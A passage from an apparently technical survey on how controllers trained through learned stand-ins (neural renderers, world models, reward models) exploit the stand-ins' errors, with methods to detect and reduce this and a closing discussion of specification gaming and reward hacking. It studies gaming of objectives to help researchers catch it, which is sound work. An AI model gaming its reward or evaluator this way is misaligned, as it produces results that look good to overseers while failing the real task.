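Choosing an anchor by its real results is again subject to the optimiser's curse, because the version with the best score has probably also been lucky. Kieto therefore used separate sets of random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in each game. After each update, the new version played its 60 games per side on the first set. A promising version then played 300 games per side on a second set, and became the new anchor only if it won at least nine more games as radiant than the old anchor. Two further sets, each with 300 games per side, were used only to report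 results.

The precaution made a visible difference. The version that looked best before the continuous retraining began won 45% of its games as radiant on the first set but only 34% on a reporting set. The final version won 74% on the set used to choose anchors and 70% on the reporting sets.

The final controller won 421 of 600 reported games as radiant, or 70.2%, and none as dire. The game favors the radiant side, which won all 300 games when the supplied network played against itself. That network also won in less than half the time the trained controller needed, so the result does not show that the controller is the better player.

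Kieto tested separately how much the retrained model helped. It started from a controller that won 53% of its radiant games and trained it for 40 updates, twice in the original model and twice in the retrained one, keeping both models fixed. The controller won 49.0% after training in the original model and 58.2% after training in the retrained one, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7). The remaining 12 points between 58.2% and 70.2% could have come from the moving anchor, the newer data, the extra computing power or the longer training.

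Even after retraining, the model predicted less than half as many hero deaths as really happened, and about a sixth as many stuns, which briefly stop a hero from acting. It predicted the right hero at about the right time for only 20% of the real deaths and almost none of the real stuns. In the real game, the controller took many risks, losing 3.3 heroes for each one it killed, and it seldom used stuns to set up a kill. Kieto infers that the controller learned the parts of the game that the model represented well. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the controller already played in much the same way before the continuous retraining.

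The study covers one game and one opponent, and Kieto ran each version of the full training loop only once. The controller also played about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions, and playing that many would be impractical with a slow renderer. The learned model outputs numbers, not pictures, so the experiment did not test whether a convincing preview would have made the collapse harder to notice.

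## How the exploits are found

The most direct way to find an exploit is to run the controller's actions in the real renderer and compare the result with the stand-in's. When real runs are scarce, researchers can compare several stand-ins with one another, but networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

### The swap test

The swap test starts with a set of targets, say 100 digits, and the strokes the controller chooses for them. The researcher draws each list of strokes with both C and R and applies the same loss to both pictures. This gives a stand-in loss, a true loss and a transfer gap for each of the 100 digits. At 20 strokes per digit, the real renderer has to draw 2,000 strokes. Nakano's printed comparisons with MyPaint were a swap test judged by eye.

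A researcher can also use the two pictures to check whether the error points toward the target. The residual is r = R(a) − x, the error is e = C(a) − R(a), and the cosine of the angle between them is r·e / (‖r‖‖e‖). A cosine near 0 means that the errors are unrelated to the residual, and a clearly negative one means that they tend to make the picture look closer to the target than it is. In the earlier 100-pixel picture, the cosine was −1 for the errors that cut the loss to a quarter and about 0 for errors of random sign.

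A negative cosine can also come from a poor fit. If MyPaint leaves dots where the target is smooth and C smooths them away, the dots appear in r and, with the opposite sign, in e, whichever strokes the controller picks. Repeating the calculation for strokes that no optimiser selected shows how much of the effect comes from selection.

A random renderer produces a gap between the true loss and the stand-in loss even when the stand-in is ideal. If C draws exactly the average of MyPaint's pictures, the true loss, averaged over runs, exceeds the stand-in loss by the summed variance of the pixels. If each pixel of a 64 by 64 canvas varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, the excess is 4,096 × 0.02², or about 1.6. The researcher can estimate this excess as half the average squared distance between two runs of the same strokes, then subtract it.

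To isolate the model's error in a learned game world, the researcher can replay the recorded actions in the real environment, as Kieto's replay tool does. Letting the controller react to the real states instead measures the performance a user would get. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, used replay to test Dreamer, an agent that learns from images inside a learned model. On four simulated control tasks, they let the controller act in the model for 50 steps, then executed the same actions in the simulator. The model systematically overestimated the reward. Its predictions were accurate when it received a new observation before each step, so the overestimate arose while it ran on its own output.

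A useful baseline is to predict that an action has no effect, which for a single brushstroke means predicting the canvas as it was before the stroke. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested three trained versions of one model on a simulated running robot, and all three predicted the effects of actions over five steps less accurately than this baseline. Their internal features changed in broadly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, but the part that encoded the robot's speed was badly wrong. A distance measured over a whole painting could hide an important local error in the same way.

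Even when the gap is zero, C may have steered the controller away from better strokes, as in Bounja and colleagues' example. One check is to nudge the controller's strokes at random in R and keep any change that lowers the true loss. If improvements are easy to find, errors in C probably misdirected the search, or the search stopped too early. This check takes many more runs of R than the swap test.

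### Error on random actions and on the controller's own

A transfer gap may mean that C draws everything slightly wrong, or that it draws the controller's strokes especially badly. To tell which, the researcher compares C's error on random strokes with its error on strokes the controller chose.

Suppose the stand-in's mean squared error per pixel is 0.002 on 1,000 random strokes and 0.010 on 1,000 of the controller's strokes. The ratio is 5, so the controller is working where the stand-in is unusually inaccurate. A uniformly inaccurate stand-in would have an error of about 0.010 on both sets and a ratio of about 1. The comparison needs 2,000 strokes from the real renderer, though the random half may already exist from validating the stand-in. Fewer strokes may be enough. If the errors on the controller's strokes have a standard deviation of 0.010, 100 independent strokes estimate their mean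 to within about 0.002. Strokes from one painting tend to be alike, so a few from each of many paintings make a better sample.

The ratio can be high even when the controller isn't exploiting C's errors. If the controller's strokes cover five times as many pixels as random ones, the error per pixel of canvas will be about five times larger even if C draws both equally well. Choosing random strokes of the same length and width removes this difference. The ratio may also be high because the task requires an unusual kind of stroke that C happens to draw badly.

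The ratio can also miss an exploit because it ignores the sign of the errors. The researcher should also subtract the true loss from the stand-in loss and compare the average difference on the two sets. This average should be slightly above zero for random strokes. A clearly negative average for the controller's strokes, together with a high ratio, is good evidence of exploitation.

### Following both losses through training

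Repeating the swap test on saved versions of the controller shows when the gap opened. The targets should stay the same, so that a change in the loss cannot come from easier or harder pictures. An invented record might look like this:

| Updates | Stand-in loss | True loss | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
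| 20,000 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The loss measured with the stand-in and the loss measured with the real renderer diverge after 10,000 updates. Between 10,000 and 20,000 updates, the stand-in loss falls by 0.06, but the pictures from the real renderer don't improve, and after 20,000 they get worse. The five checks take 10,000 strokes on the real renderer, since each check draws 100 digits with 20 strokes per digit.

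*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) plots predicted and real performance for a simulated swimming robot whose controller trained in a single learned model. By the end of each round of training, predicted performance had risen and real performance had fallen.

Widely spaced checks can miss the point where the stand-in's results diverge from the renderer's. In Kieto's battle game, the controller collapsed within four to six updates, so a test every ten updates could have come too late.

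### Sweeping one input

In an input sweep, the researcher tests C for strange behaviour by taking one stroke, holding eleven of its twelve numbers fixed, and moving the remaining one in small steps. If brush size has ten levels, adding nine values in each of the nine gaps gives 91 pictures from C and only ten from R. A plot of line width against brush size shows whether C passes smoothly from one level to the next, jumps, or stops responding. Nakano's sweep of the brush-lifting flag revealed the flicker between its two valid values.

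For a continuous input, R can draw every step, so the sweep also compares how the two losses change, which is one of the few direct checks on C's slopes. For a discrete input, counting how many of the controller's chosen values lie between valid levels takes even less computation, because it needs no pictures.

Sweeping one input at a time cannot find errors that depend on a combination of inputs. Nakano's thick digits came from strokes that were both short and highly curved, which involves several coordinates. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs, so testing every pair with ten values per input takes 6,600 strokes. That is feasible, but covering all twelve inputs together is not. It therefore helps to start the sweeps from strokes that the controller uses.

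### Scoring with a second stand-in

If running R takes too long, the researcher can train a second stand-in and use it to score the controller's strokes. The main added work is another training run, which took 5 to 15 hours for Huang and colleagues' stand-in. If the loss is 0.10 under the first network and 0.30 under the second, at least one network is wrong.

Checking with a second stand-in works to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, each with a true loss of 1.0, the action that looked best had a predicted loss of 0.84. A second stand-in with independent errors would give that action a loss of 1.0 on average, because its errors played no part in the choice. If the two networks' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second stand-in would give about 0.87 on average, revealing only a fifth of the gap between 0.84 and 1.0.

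The best evidence on this point comes from reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 resulting models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They used one model to pick the best of up to 64 answers and scored that answer with the others. Models that shared the picking model's pretraining rated the answer higher than models with different pretraining did. A second stand-in should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, including in its random training strokes and its design. Nakano's autoencoder and GAN would make a better pair than two copies of either.

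### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble extends the idea to several networks. Kurutach and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training a controller. They tested it on six simulated robots, from a swimmer to a humanoid, and repeated the following steps:

1. Run the controller in the real environment for 3,000 time steps, or 6,000 for the humanoid, and add the results to the data.
2. Fit every model to the same data. The models differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they receive the examples.
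3. Train the controller on imagined runs, picking a model at random to predict each step.
4. After every five updates, estimate the controller's performance separately in each model. Continue while it has improved in more than 70% of them, which means at least four out of five. If this keeps failing for 25 updates, return to step 1.

The method performed as well as controllers trained without a learned model, with about one hundredth as much real data. Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models gave better results than a single model, most clearly on the harder robots. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the ensemble also generated the training runs.

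A separate experiment kept five models for training and changed only the rule for stopping. Stopping by the ensemble's vote worked well across tasks. Stopping after a fixed number of updates also worked, but only if the researchers chose the right number. Stopping according to real performance was not the best rule. Kurutach and colleagues explain that it was too cautious, so the controller explored less and the models received poorer data. This would not affect a painting agent trained through a frozen stand-in, because the agent does not collect the stand-in's training data.

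The vote requires no extra real runs, but fitting the ensemble took most of the computing time. On one graphics processor, the whole procedure took about 10 hours for the swimmer and four and a half days for a four-legged robot.

Other methods use the spread of the models' predictions as a warning of error, or subtract a measure of it from the reward, as Spieler and Behnke do. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested this warning on controllers that exploited their models. They found it still useful, though less so on one of the two robots tested. They picked the five controllers whose rewards the model overestimated most, then replayed each predicted step in the true simulator. On a running robot, the rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and the true error was 0.61, compared with 0.82 on ordinary data from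 other controllers. On a hopping robot, it was 0.79 in both cases.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. Vakalis tested five predictors built on one shared image encoder. Their disagreement ranked errors well for actions like those in training, with a correlation of 0.678, but no better than chance for random actions, where the correlation was 0.027. In two other families of models, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417.

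Berger and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next step of Dreamer's model. From unfamiliar starting states, the networks disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to normal levels. Over 50 steps, however, the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The researchers suggest that the model drifts towards familiar states, where the networks agree, even when the real robot is in a different state.

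Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured the error as the physical distance between the predicted and actual positions of a block that a robot pushes. The correlation between this error and disagreement was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 by step 15. When they made the floor slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

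A renderer does not normally change while a controller trains, so the slippery floor is a loose comparison. Khan and Šiljak's test of unfamiliar actions is a closer one. By the tenth step, such actions had increased the error by a factor of 2.6 and disagreement by a factor of only 1.2. The study covers one task and three networks, which had far less training than the published model they copied, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

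### Why networks can share an error

A short identity shows which errors an ensemble can detect. Let C₁ to C_K be the stand-ins' pictures of one stroke and C̄ their average. Then

average of |C_k − R|² = |C̄ − R|² + average of |C_k − C̄|².

The left-hand side is the typical squared error. The last term is the disagreement, which can be computed without a real render. The middle term is the error that the networks share, which can be measured only by running R. If five stand-ins all draw a line about 8 pixels wide where MyPaint draws one 5 pixels wide, their disagreement is near zero, but each is wrong by about 3 pixels.

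Adding more networks to an ensemble does not remove the error they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for reward models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Training against a larger ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors average to zero, but the exploitation persists if the models share an error.

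Stand-ins can share errors because their data lack the same information. Nakano discarded MyPaint's transparency data, so every network trained on the remaining images would have had to infer a stroke's opacity from the same evidence. Networks of similar design also tend to fill gaps in similar ways, for instance by drawing a medium line between two brush sizes. Sharing a training loss has the same effect, since any network can lower its squared error by blurring dots whose positions it cannot predict.

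Khan and Šiljak traced their result to the networks' failure to use the block's movement between the three input frames. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one barely changed the error, even on the slippery floor, where the block's motion mattered most. None of the networks could detect the changed physics, so the change did not make their predictions disagree.

Agreement is weak evidence that a stand-in is right. Strong disagreement is good evidence of an error, because if two pictures of the same stroke are a distance D apart, at least one of them is at least D/2 from the real picture.

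### How often to run the real renderer

At ten minutes per image, a renderer produces 144 images a day, so the researcher must choose which actions to check and when. The same problem arises in evolutionary design, where a single simulation can take hours. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, warns that a search using only an approximate model is very likely to converge on a false optimum. Some methods in the survey re-evaluate the best candidate of each generation with the real function, while others re-evaluate random candidates, or a whole generation at fixed intervals.

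A fixed interval between checks can be wasteful when the model is accurate and too long when it is not. Jin notes that a fixed interval can also make the search oscillate strongly when the model's errors are large. The patent *Approximate fitness functions* instead sets how often to check by the model's accuracy around the current candidates. For a painting agent, this would mean running the swap test more often as the gap widens.

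Checking the best candidates catches exploits well, but it gives a biased estimate of average performance. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) estimate the average by combining many simulated trials with a few real ones chosen at random. For painting, the estimate is the average stand-in loss over all targets plus the average transfer gap over the random sample. If the stand-in loss averages 0.20 over 1,000 digits and the gap averages 0.15 over a random 50 of them, the estimated true loss is 0.35.

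The estimate's precision depends mainly on how much the gap varies. If the gap's standard deviation is 0.05, its average over 50 digits has a standard error of 0.007. Using only the 50 true losses, with a standard deviation of 0.10, would give a standard error of 0.014. Exploitation can make the gap vary more than the true loss, in which case the stand-in does not improve the estimate. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real robot trials, but also found a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The estimate applies only to the controller that produced the sample, because further training can widen the gap.

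Choosing between versions of a controller can use up most of the real runs. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, this selection took about 38,000 real games. Kieto suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few games per update could replace most of those games.

The cases used to select a controller cannot also be used to report its performance. Suppose 20 versions of a painting agent all have a true loss of 0.35, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.014. The best of the 20 will appear to have a loss of about 0.32. Measuring the selected agent on a fresh set of digits removes this bias, which is why Kieto kept separate seed sets for choosing and reporting. A second stand-in used to help choose the controller needs the same care, because its errors also affect the choice.

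Even a reporting set becomes less reliable if researchers test on it repeatedly. Kieto's final controller scored best of the 13 controllers tested on the first reporting set, winning 71.0% of its games as radiant. It won 69.3% on the second set, so any bias from the repeated tests was probably small.

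## How exploitation is reduced, and what each method costs

Researchers can reduce exploitation by refitting the stand-in as the controller changes, drawing the training pictures with the real renderer, replacing the stand-in with a hand-written differentiable renderer, or penalising actions on which the stand-in is likely to be wrong. All four methods leave some error, and they differ greatly in how many real renders they need.

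### Refitting the stand-in near the current solution

Frans and Cheng kept their stand-in frozen but suggested that updating it repeatedly would probably improve the images. Kieto took this approach with a learned battle game, retraining it continuously.

ZeroGrads, the method of Fischer and Ritschel, refits its stand-in at every step. The stand-in is a small network, h, that predicts the loss directly from the settings without drawing a picture. It only has to be accurate near the current solution. To match a target image, the method starts with random settings θ and an untrained h, then repeats four steps:

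1. Pick a few points near θ by adding random noise to it.
2. Shift each point slightly with a second, smaller dose of noise, run the real renderer there and measure the true loss.
3. Adjust h so that its prediction at each unshifted point moves closer to the loss measured at the shifted one.
4. Move θ a small step down the slope of h.

The small shift in step 2 smooths the loss. Suppose the loss is 0 for brush sizes of 5.5 or more and 1 for smaller sizes. At size 5.3, the real slope is zero. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.2, it moves the size past 5.5 in 16% of cases, so the average loss is 0.84. At size 5.4, it does so in 31% of cases, and the average loss is 0.69. Because the average loss falls as the brush grows, h can learn a useful slope even where the renderer's slope is zero.

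An error in h should not last long. If h predicts a dip in the loss that doesn't exist, θ moves towards it, the next samples come from there, and the measured losses correct the prediction. Obeed and Jian found that correcting a stand-in only at the current design can leave its slope wrong, so it matters that the samples are spread around the solution.

Fischer and Ritschel compared ZeroGrads with simplified versions of itself and with two other ways of estimating slopes. They recorded each method's error at the point where ZeroGrads had removed 95% of its own. The figures are multiples of ZeroGrads' error:

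| Method | Rendering | Procedural modelling | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGrads without smoothing | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| ZeroGrads with samples from the whole range | 12.3 | 613.4 | 22.4 |
| ZeroGrads with a quadratic formula in place of the network | 8.9 | 792.4 | 16.3 |
| Nudging each setting in turn | 24.5 | 654.3 | 10.2 |
| Fischer and Ritschel's earlier method | 11.0 | 323.6 | 3.3 |

Staying local clearly helped, and smoothing mattered less than one might expect. The ratios in the hundreds are hard to interpret. A method that made no progress would be only about 20 times behind at that point, so these ratios must reflect runs that got worse or the way the paper combined its tasks.

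In one of the harder tests, which resembles training a painting agent, Fischer and Ritschel trained a network to place ten points of a curve so that an ordinary, non-differentiable program would draw a digit. The inputs to h were the network's 8,764 weights. Given the same number of samples, only ZeroGrads produced recognizable output for all ten digits.

ZeroGrads needed two real renders per step for most tasks with up to 336 settings, and 16 to 20 for larger tasks. Nudging each setting in turn would take 2,048 renders per step for a task with 1,024 settings. ZeroGrads also handled a brick pattern outside the training range of Hu and colleagues' pretrained stand-in.

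The method can get stuck in a local minimum, and it uses up some renders at the start while h is still close to random. Its slopes varied far less from step to step than those of two competing methods, but Fischer and Ritschel point out that slopes with low variance can still be wrong.

In their failure case, the optimiser had to reproduce a photograph of a room by choosing each object from ten options and moving it into place. It lowered the image error by pushing objects out of the frame, and then could not recover. The real renderer drew those pictures, so the true loss did fall. Refitting the stand-in cannot prevent such failures, because the fault is in the loss.

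### Real pictures with the stand-in's slopes

A researcher can also keep the stand-in C but stop using its pictures. The real renderer R draws every stroke during training, the loss compares R's picture with the target, and C supplies only the slopes. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives a formula that achieves this in ordinary machine learning software. In the notation used here, it is

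P(a) = R(a) + C(a) − stop(C(a)),

where "stop" leaves a value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant. The two C terms cancel, so P(a) is exactly the real picture. When the software calculates slopes, it ignores R and the constant, so the slope of P is the slope of C.

With squared pixel error, the change in the method is easy to see. With the residual r and the error e as before, let R′ and C′ be the slopes of the two pictures with respect to one setting. The slope of the loss is

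- 2r·R′ for the real renderer, if R′ were available and useful;
- 2(r + e)·C′ when C draws the pictures;
- 2r·C′ when R draws the pictures and C supplies the slopes.

The error e disappears from the last expression, so the controller can no longer lower its training loss by finding strokes that C draws wrongly. The loss curve now shows the true loss, so any remaining problems are visible in it.

Wright, Onodera and colleagues tested this change in an optical experiment, reported in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022). They trained laser pulses passing through a crystal to recognise vowels by adjusting part of each pulse's spectrum. Training entirely inside a digital model of the optics gave at most about 40% accuracy, even though the researchers considered the model very accurate. When the real optics produced the outputs and the model supplied the slopes,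 accuracy reached 93%. The signal passed through the crystal several times, so small errors in the model probably built up with each pass.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, tested the same idea on simulated robots. They trained one version of a controller on movements from the physics simulator and another on movements predicted by a learned model. Both versions took their slopes from the learned model. Using the simulator's movements nearly doubled final performance on average and brought the slopes closer to the exact ones, which the researchers could calculate because their test simulator was differentiable. The slopes were probably more accurate because they were evaluated at states the robot had really reached. The researchers also kept refitting the model to new data throughout training, so the good results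 came from both remedies.

Results from audio are less encouraging. Steinmetz, Bryan and Reiss (2022), in *Style transfer of audio effects with differentiable signal processing*, trained a network to set the controls of an equaliser and a compressor so that one recording would take on the production style of another. They compared several ways of getting slopes:

- A neural stand-in processed the sound both in training and in use.
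- In a "half-hybrid", the stand-in served for training and the real effects replaced it afterwards.
- In a "full hybrid", the real effects also processed the sound during training, and the stand-in supplied only the slopes.
- With no stand-in at all, the researchers nudged all the controls at once in random directions and estimated the slopes from the change in the loss.
- They rewrote the effects in differentiable form.

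The rewritten effects performed best overall, and random nudging came second, though its training was unstable. Steinmetz and colleagues concluded that the hybrids "do not perform well". So using the real effects during training did not make up for the errors in the stand-in's slopes. Steinmetz and colleagues list better training of stand-ins and hybrids as future work.

### How wrong slopes still mislead

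An invented example based on Nakano's thick digits shows what can go wrong. Let u, between 0 and 2, measure how tightly a stroke curls. MyPaint draws a line 5 − u pixels wide, while C draws one 5 + 3u pixels wide. The target line is 8 pixels wide, and the loss is the squared difference in width. At u = 0 both programs draw a 5-pixel line, so the loss is 9.

If C draws the training pictures, the controller raises u to 1, where C's line is exactly 8 pixels wide. The stand-in loss is zero and the true loss is 16. If MyPaint draws the pictures and C supplies the slopes, the controller's first line is 3 pixels too thin. According to C's slope, more curl would thicken the line, so the controller raises u. The real line gets thinner instead, which increases the residual and pushes u up faster until u reaches its limit of 2. The true loss is then 25.

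The real pictures have made the outcome worse, but the researcher can see the loss climb from 9 to 25 and stop the run. With C's pictures, the loss would have fallen smoothly to zero.

A small step lowers the true loss only if the gradient from C lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Physics, Different Gradients* that a gradient derived separately from a physics simulation may not match the simulation, and need not be the gradient of any loss. Training that follows such a gradient is not guaranteed to settle at a minimum.

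A test can show whether learned slopes are good enough. *DiffGR00T* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, treats its learned model as a source of directions and not as a reliable estimate of the reward. In 87 test cases, the researchers moved the robot's actions slightly along the model's slope and measured the true reward, which rose by 0.014 on average. The predicted and true changes correlated at 0.689, so the slopes were useful on average but not in every case. A painting researcher could run the same test with two real pictures per case.

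*∇Mimic* (2026) compares a learned model's slopes with a simulator's exact ones, also for a humanoid. The two agreed for most of the data but differed where the exact slopes were steepest. In the top 0.1%, the learned slopes were typically less than half as large, and some pointed the opposite way. This smoothing can help, because exact slopes can become enormous when a foot hits the ground. *∇Mimic* notes that earlier attempts to train whole-body control with exact slopes had failed, while training with a learned model's slopes had succeeded.

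A stand-in's slopes may also be accurate only near its training data. *Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the slopes of a stand-in for a particle detector simulation with slopes estimated from the real simulation. Further training improved the match near the training configuration, but the paper still describes the stand-in's slopes as preliminary.

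### A renderer written by hand

Training a network to imitate a renderer is unnecessary if someone can write a renderer that has useful slopes. Kotovenko, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Style Transfer*, first trained a network on strokes from FluidPaint, a painting program that runs in a web browser. Its strokes looked satisfactory, but it needed too much memory to draw thousands of them at once. They therefore wrote a simple renderer that works as follows:

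1. Mark ten points along each stroke's curve.
2. For each pixel, measure the distance D to the nearest of these points.
3. Colour the pixel if D is less than the stroke's width w. To avoid a hard edge, use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as w − D increases.
4. Where strokes overlap, give the pixel the colour of the nearest one. A softmax makes this choice gradual as well.

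If the sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−4(w − D))), a pixel half a unit inside the edge gets 88% of the stroke's colour and one half a unit outside gets 12%. Moving the stroke slightly changes both values, so the slope is neither zero nor undefined. The program uses only the 20 nearest strokes for each pixel, which cuts the table of distances for 5,000 strokes from about 13 gigabytes to 52 megabytes.

Kotovenko and colleagues reconstructed photographs of faces with lower squared error than Huang and colleagues' painting agent, which had trained through a learned stand-in. The error was 20% lower with 200 strokes and 49% lower with 1,000.

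The comparison is weak evidence about the stand-in's errors, because the two systems also search differently. Kotovenko and colleagues adjusted the strokes of each picture directly, which is slower, whereas Huang and colleagues' agent had learned to paint any picture it received. Kotovenko and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted 10,000 strokes to a Van Gogh self-portrait with their handwritten renderer and with their own trained network. They found the results comparable, though the network took longer and needed more careful tuning.

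If the handwritten renderer also draws the final picture, there is no transfer gap. The gap returns if the strokes have to be drawn in MyPaint, because the handwritten renderer is then only another stand-in. It draws flat colour without bristle marks, and a controller could exploit its soft edges. A pixel halfway between a black stroke and a white one comes out grey, so the controller could produce greys that a program with hard edges would not draw. The rewritten audio effects have the same limitation, since Steinmetz and colleagues describe them as only an approximation of the originals.

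Writing such a renderer takes expertise and some knowledge of how the original behaves. The task is manageable for a plain brushstroke but much harder for a closed-source package with hundreds of functions.

### Penalising doubtful actions

The remaining method changes the loss so that the controller avoids actions on which the stand-in may be wrong. With several stand-ins, the researcher can use their disagreement as a warning. Write S̄(a) for their average loss and u(a) for the spread of their losses. The controller then minimises

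S̄(a) + λu(a),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to subtract λu from the reward. This is common in offline reinforcement learning, where the controller must learn from a fixed set of recordings.

Suppose an odd, curly stroke has an average loss of 0.20 and a spread of 0.15, while an ordinary stroke has a loss of 0.30 and a spread of 0.02. The curly stroke has the lower loss until a penalty of λ times the spread is added. With λ = 2, the totals are 0.50 for the curly stroke and 0.34 for the ordinary one.

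The penalty also improves on the earlier guarantee, which depended on the stand-in's largest error anywhere. Suppose λu(a) is at least as large as the error in S̄(a) for every action. Let â be the action with the lowest penalised loss and b any other action. Then

T(â) ≤ S̄(â) + λu(â) ≤ S̄(b) + λu(b) ≤ T(b) + 2λu(b).

The chosen action is therefore at most 2λu(b) worse than any other action b. A large error elsewhere does no harm as long as the penalty there is at least as large. If the best action lies where the networks agree closely, the controller will choose one nearly as good.

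The penalty assumes that the networks disagree enough to cover the error, but networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. If the curly stroke had a spread of only 0.02, its penalised loss would be 0.24 and the exploit would be chosen again. The penalty can also shrink as the error grows, as it would have on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to choose. The controller exploits the stand-in if λ is too low, and avoids good actions merely because they are unusual if it is too high. Lu, Ball and colleagues searched systematically over the type of penalty, its strength, the number of models and the length of the imagined runs. The best combinations were very different from the ones researchers had set by hand, and performed much better.

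Some methods, such as Kieto's anchor and Zheng and colleagues' penalty on widely spaced points, keep the controller near familiar behaviour and need no ensemble. Trabucco and colleagues made the stand-in itself cautious by training it to lower its predictions on the suspect designs that their gradient search produced and to raise them on designs from the data. They reported better designs than several earlier methods produced. All these methods also discourage real improvements that lie far from the data.

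A related approach favours actions that still work after a small change. In sharpness-aware training, the optimiser minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current settings. *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training* reports that this allows accurate training with an inaccurate digital model. Like a higher temperature in the Doom experiment, it should defeat exploits that depend on exact values. It would not remove an error that affects a wide range of strokes, such as drawing every curly stroke too thick.

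### Comparing the costs

| Method | Real renders | Error that remains | Needs a fast renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting near the solution (ZeroGrads) | 2 to 20 per step, for each new target | Wrong slopes between samples, and the effect of smoothing | Helpful |
| Real pictures with learned slopes | One for every stroke in training | Wrong slopes | Yes |
| Handwritten differentiable renderer | None in training | Any difference from the program that draws the final picture | No |
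| Penalty on doubtful actions | The stand-in's training data, plus tests to set the penalty | Errors the networks share, and good actions avoided | No |

Whether an agent can train with the real renderer throughout depends on how many renders it needs and how long each one takes. A painting agent that trains for 10,000 updates, each on 64 pictures of 20 strokes, needs 12.8 million strokes rendered. At a thousandth of a second per stroke, rendering adds under four hours to training and gives the researcher a true loss curve. At ten minutes per stroke, it would take more than 240 years.

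If ZeroGrads takes 1,000 steps to match one target, with two renders per step, the 2,000 renders take about two weeks at ten minutes per image. Hu and colleagues used 300,000 training images for each pattern generator, but the same images served for any number of targets. On these figures, ZeroGrads needs fewer renders only if there are fewer than 150 targets per generator.

When the renderer is slow and there are many targets, a frozen stand-in with a penalty may be the only practical choice, and the researcher can use the few available real renders for swap tests. Hu and colleagues' last stage, which puts the real generator back and readjusts only the filters, also adds little computation. A penalty is less necessary with a fast program such as MyPaint, because the researcher can draw the training pictures with the real program and use the same strokes to keep refitting the stand-in. Those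 renders give the true loss and also help to correct the stand-in's slopes.

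## What the case shows about specification gaming against learned simulators

Researchers disagree about whether a controller that exploits a stand-in is gaming its specification, because they disagree about whether the flaw is in the simulator or the loss. The remedies differ in the same way, since refitting the stand-in corrects the simulator, while penalizing doubtful actions corrects the loss. A theorem from 2026 partly settles the question by showing that every exploit of a learned model has a counterpart in which the simulator is right and the reward is wrong.

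### The case for and against the label

Nakano's controller met its objective as written by making the distance between the target and the stand-in's picture small. But Nakano wanted a digit in MyPaint, and MyPaint drew something else. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition of specification gaming, which covers the training environment as well as the objective.

They also apply the definition to simulator bugs. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They call the problem "a failure of abstraction", because the designer had assumed something false about the simulated physics. They compare it to a traffic system whose designers wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes. A researcher who replaces MyPaint with a network similarly assumes that the network draws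 every stroke the controller might choose much as MyPaint would.

The argument against calling this specification gaming is that the researcher stated the goal correctly. The distance was the right measure, but it was applied to the neural renderer's picture instead of MyPaint's. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a collection of cases, states that gaming occurs "when the objective is poorly specified", and limits the term to clear hacks, not poor solutions. Yet the collection came to include the vanishing fireballs from Doom, where the objective, survival time, was correct.

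The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate faults with separate tests. The developer checks for reward hacking by looking for a loophole in the reward, and for a simulator bug by trying to reproduce the impossible behaviour with a scripted controller. Nakano's thick digits would count as a simulator bug under the second test, since anyone could get the same impossible line by sending short, curved strokes to the stand-in by hand.

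The terms are unsettled. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, but then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking and exploiting environmental bugs as another.

The distinction affects which data to collect. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) splits the error in a controller's predicted total reward into a part from the model of the environment and a part from the model of the reward. It derives how to divide a fixed budget between recording what actions do and labelling how good the results are. A painting agent's loss is an exact formula, so the whole budget should go to real renders.

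### Flawed objectives and flawed environments

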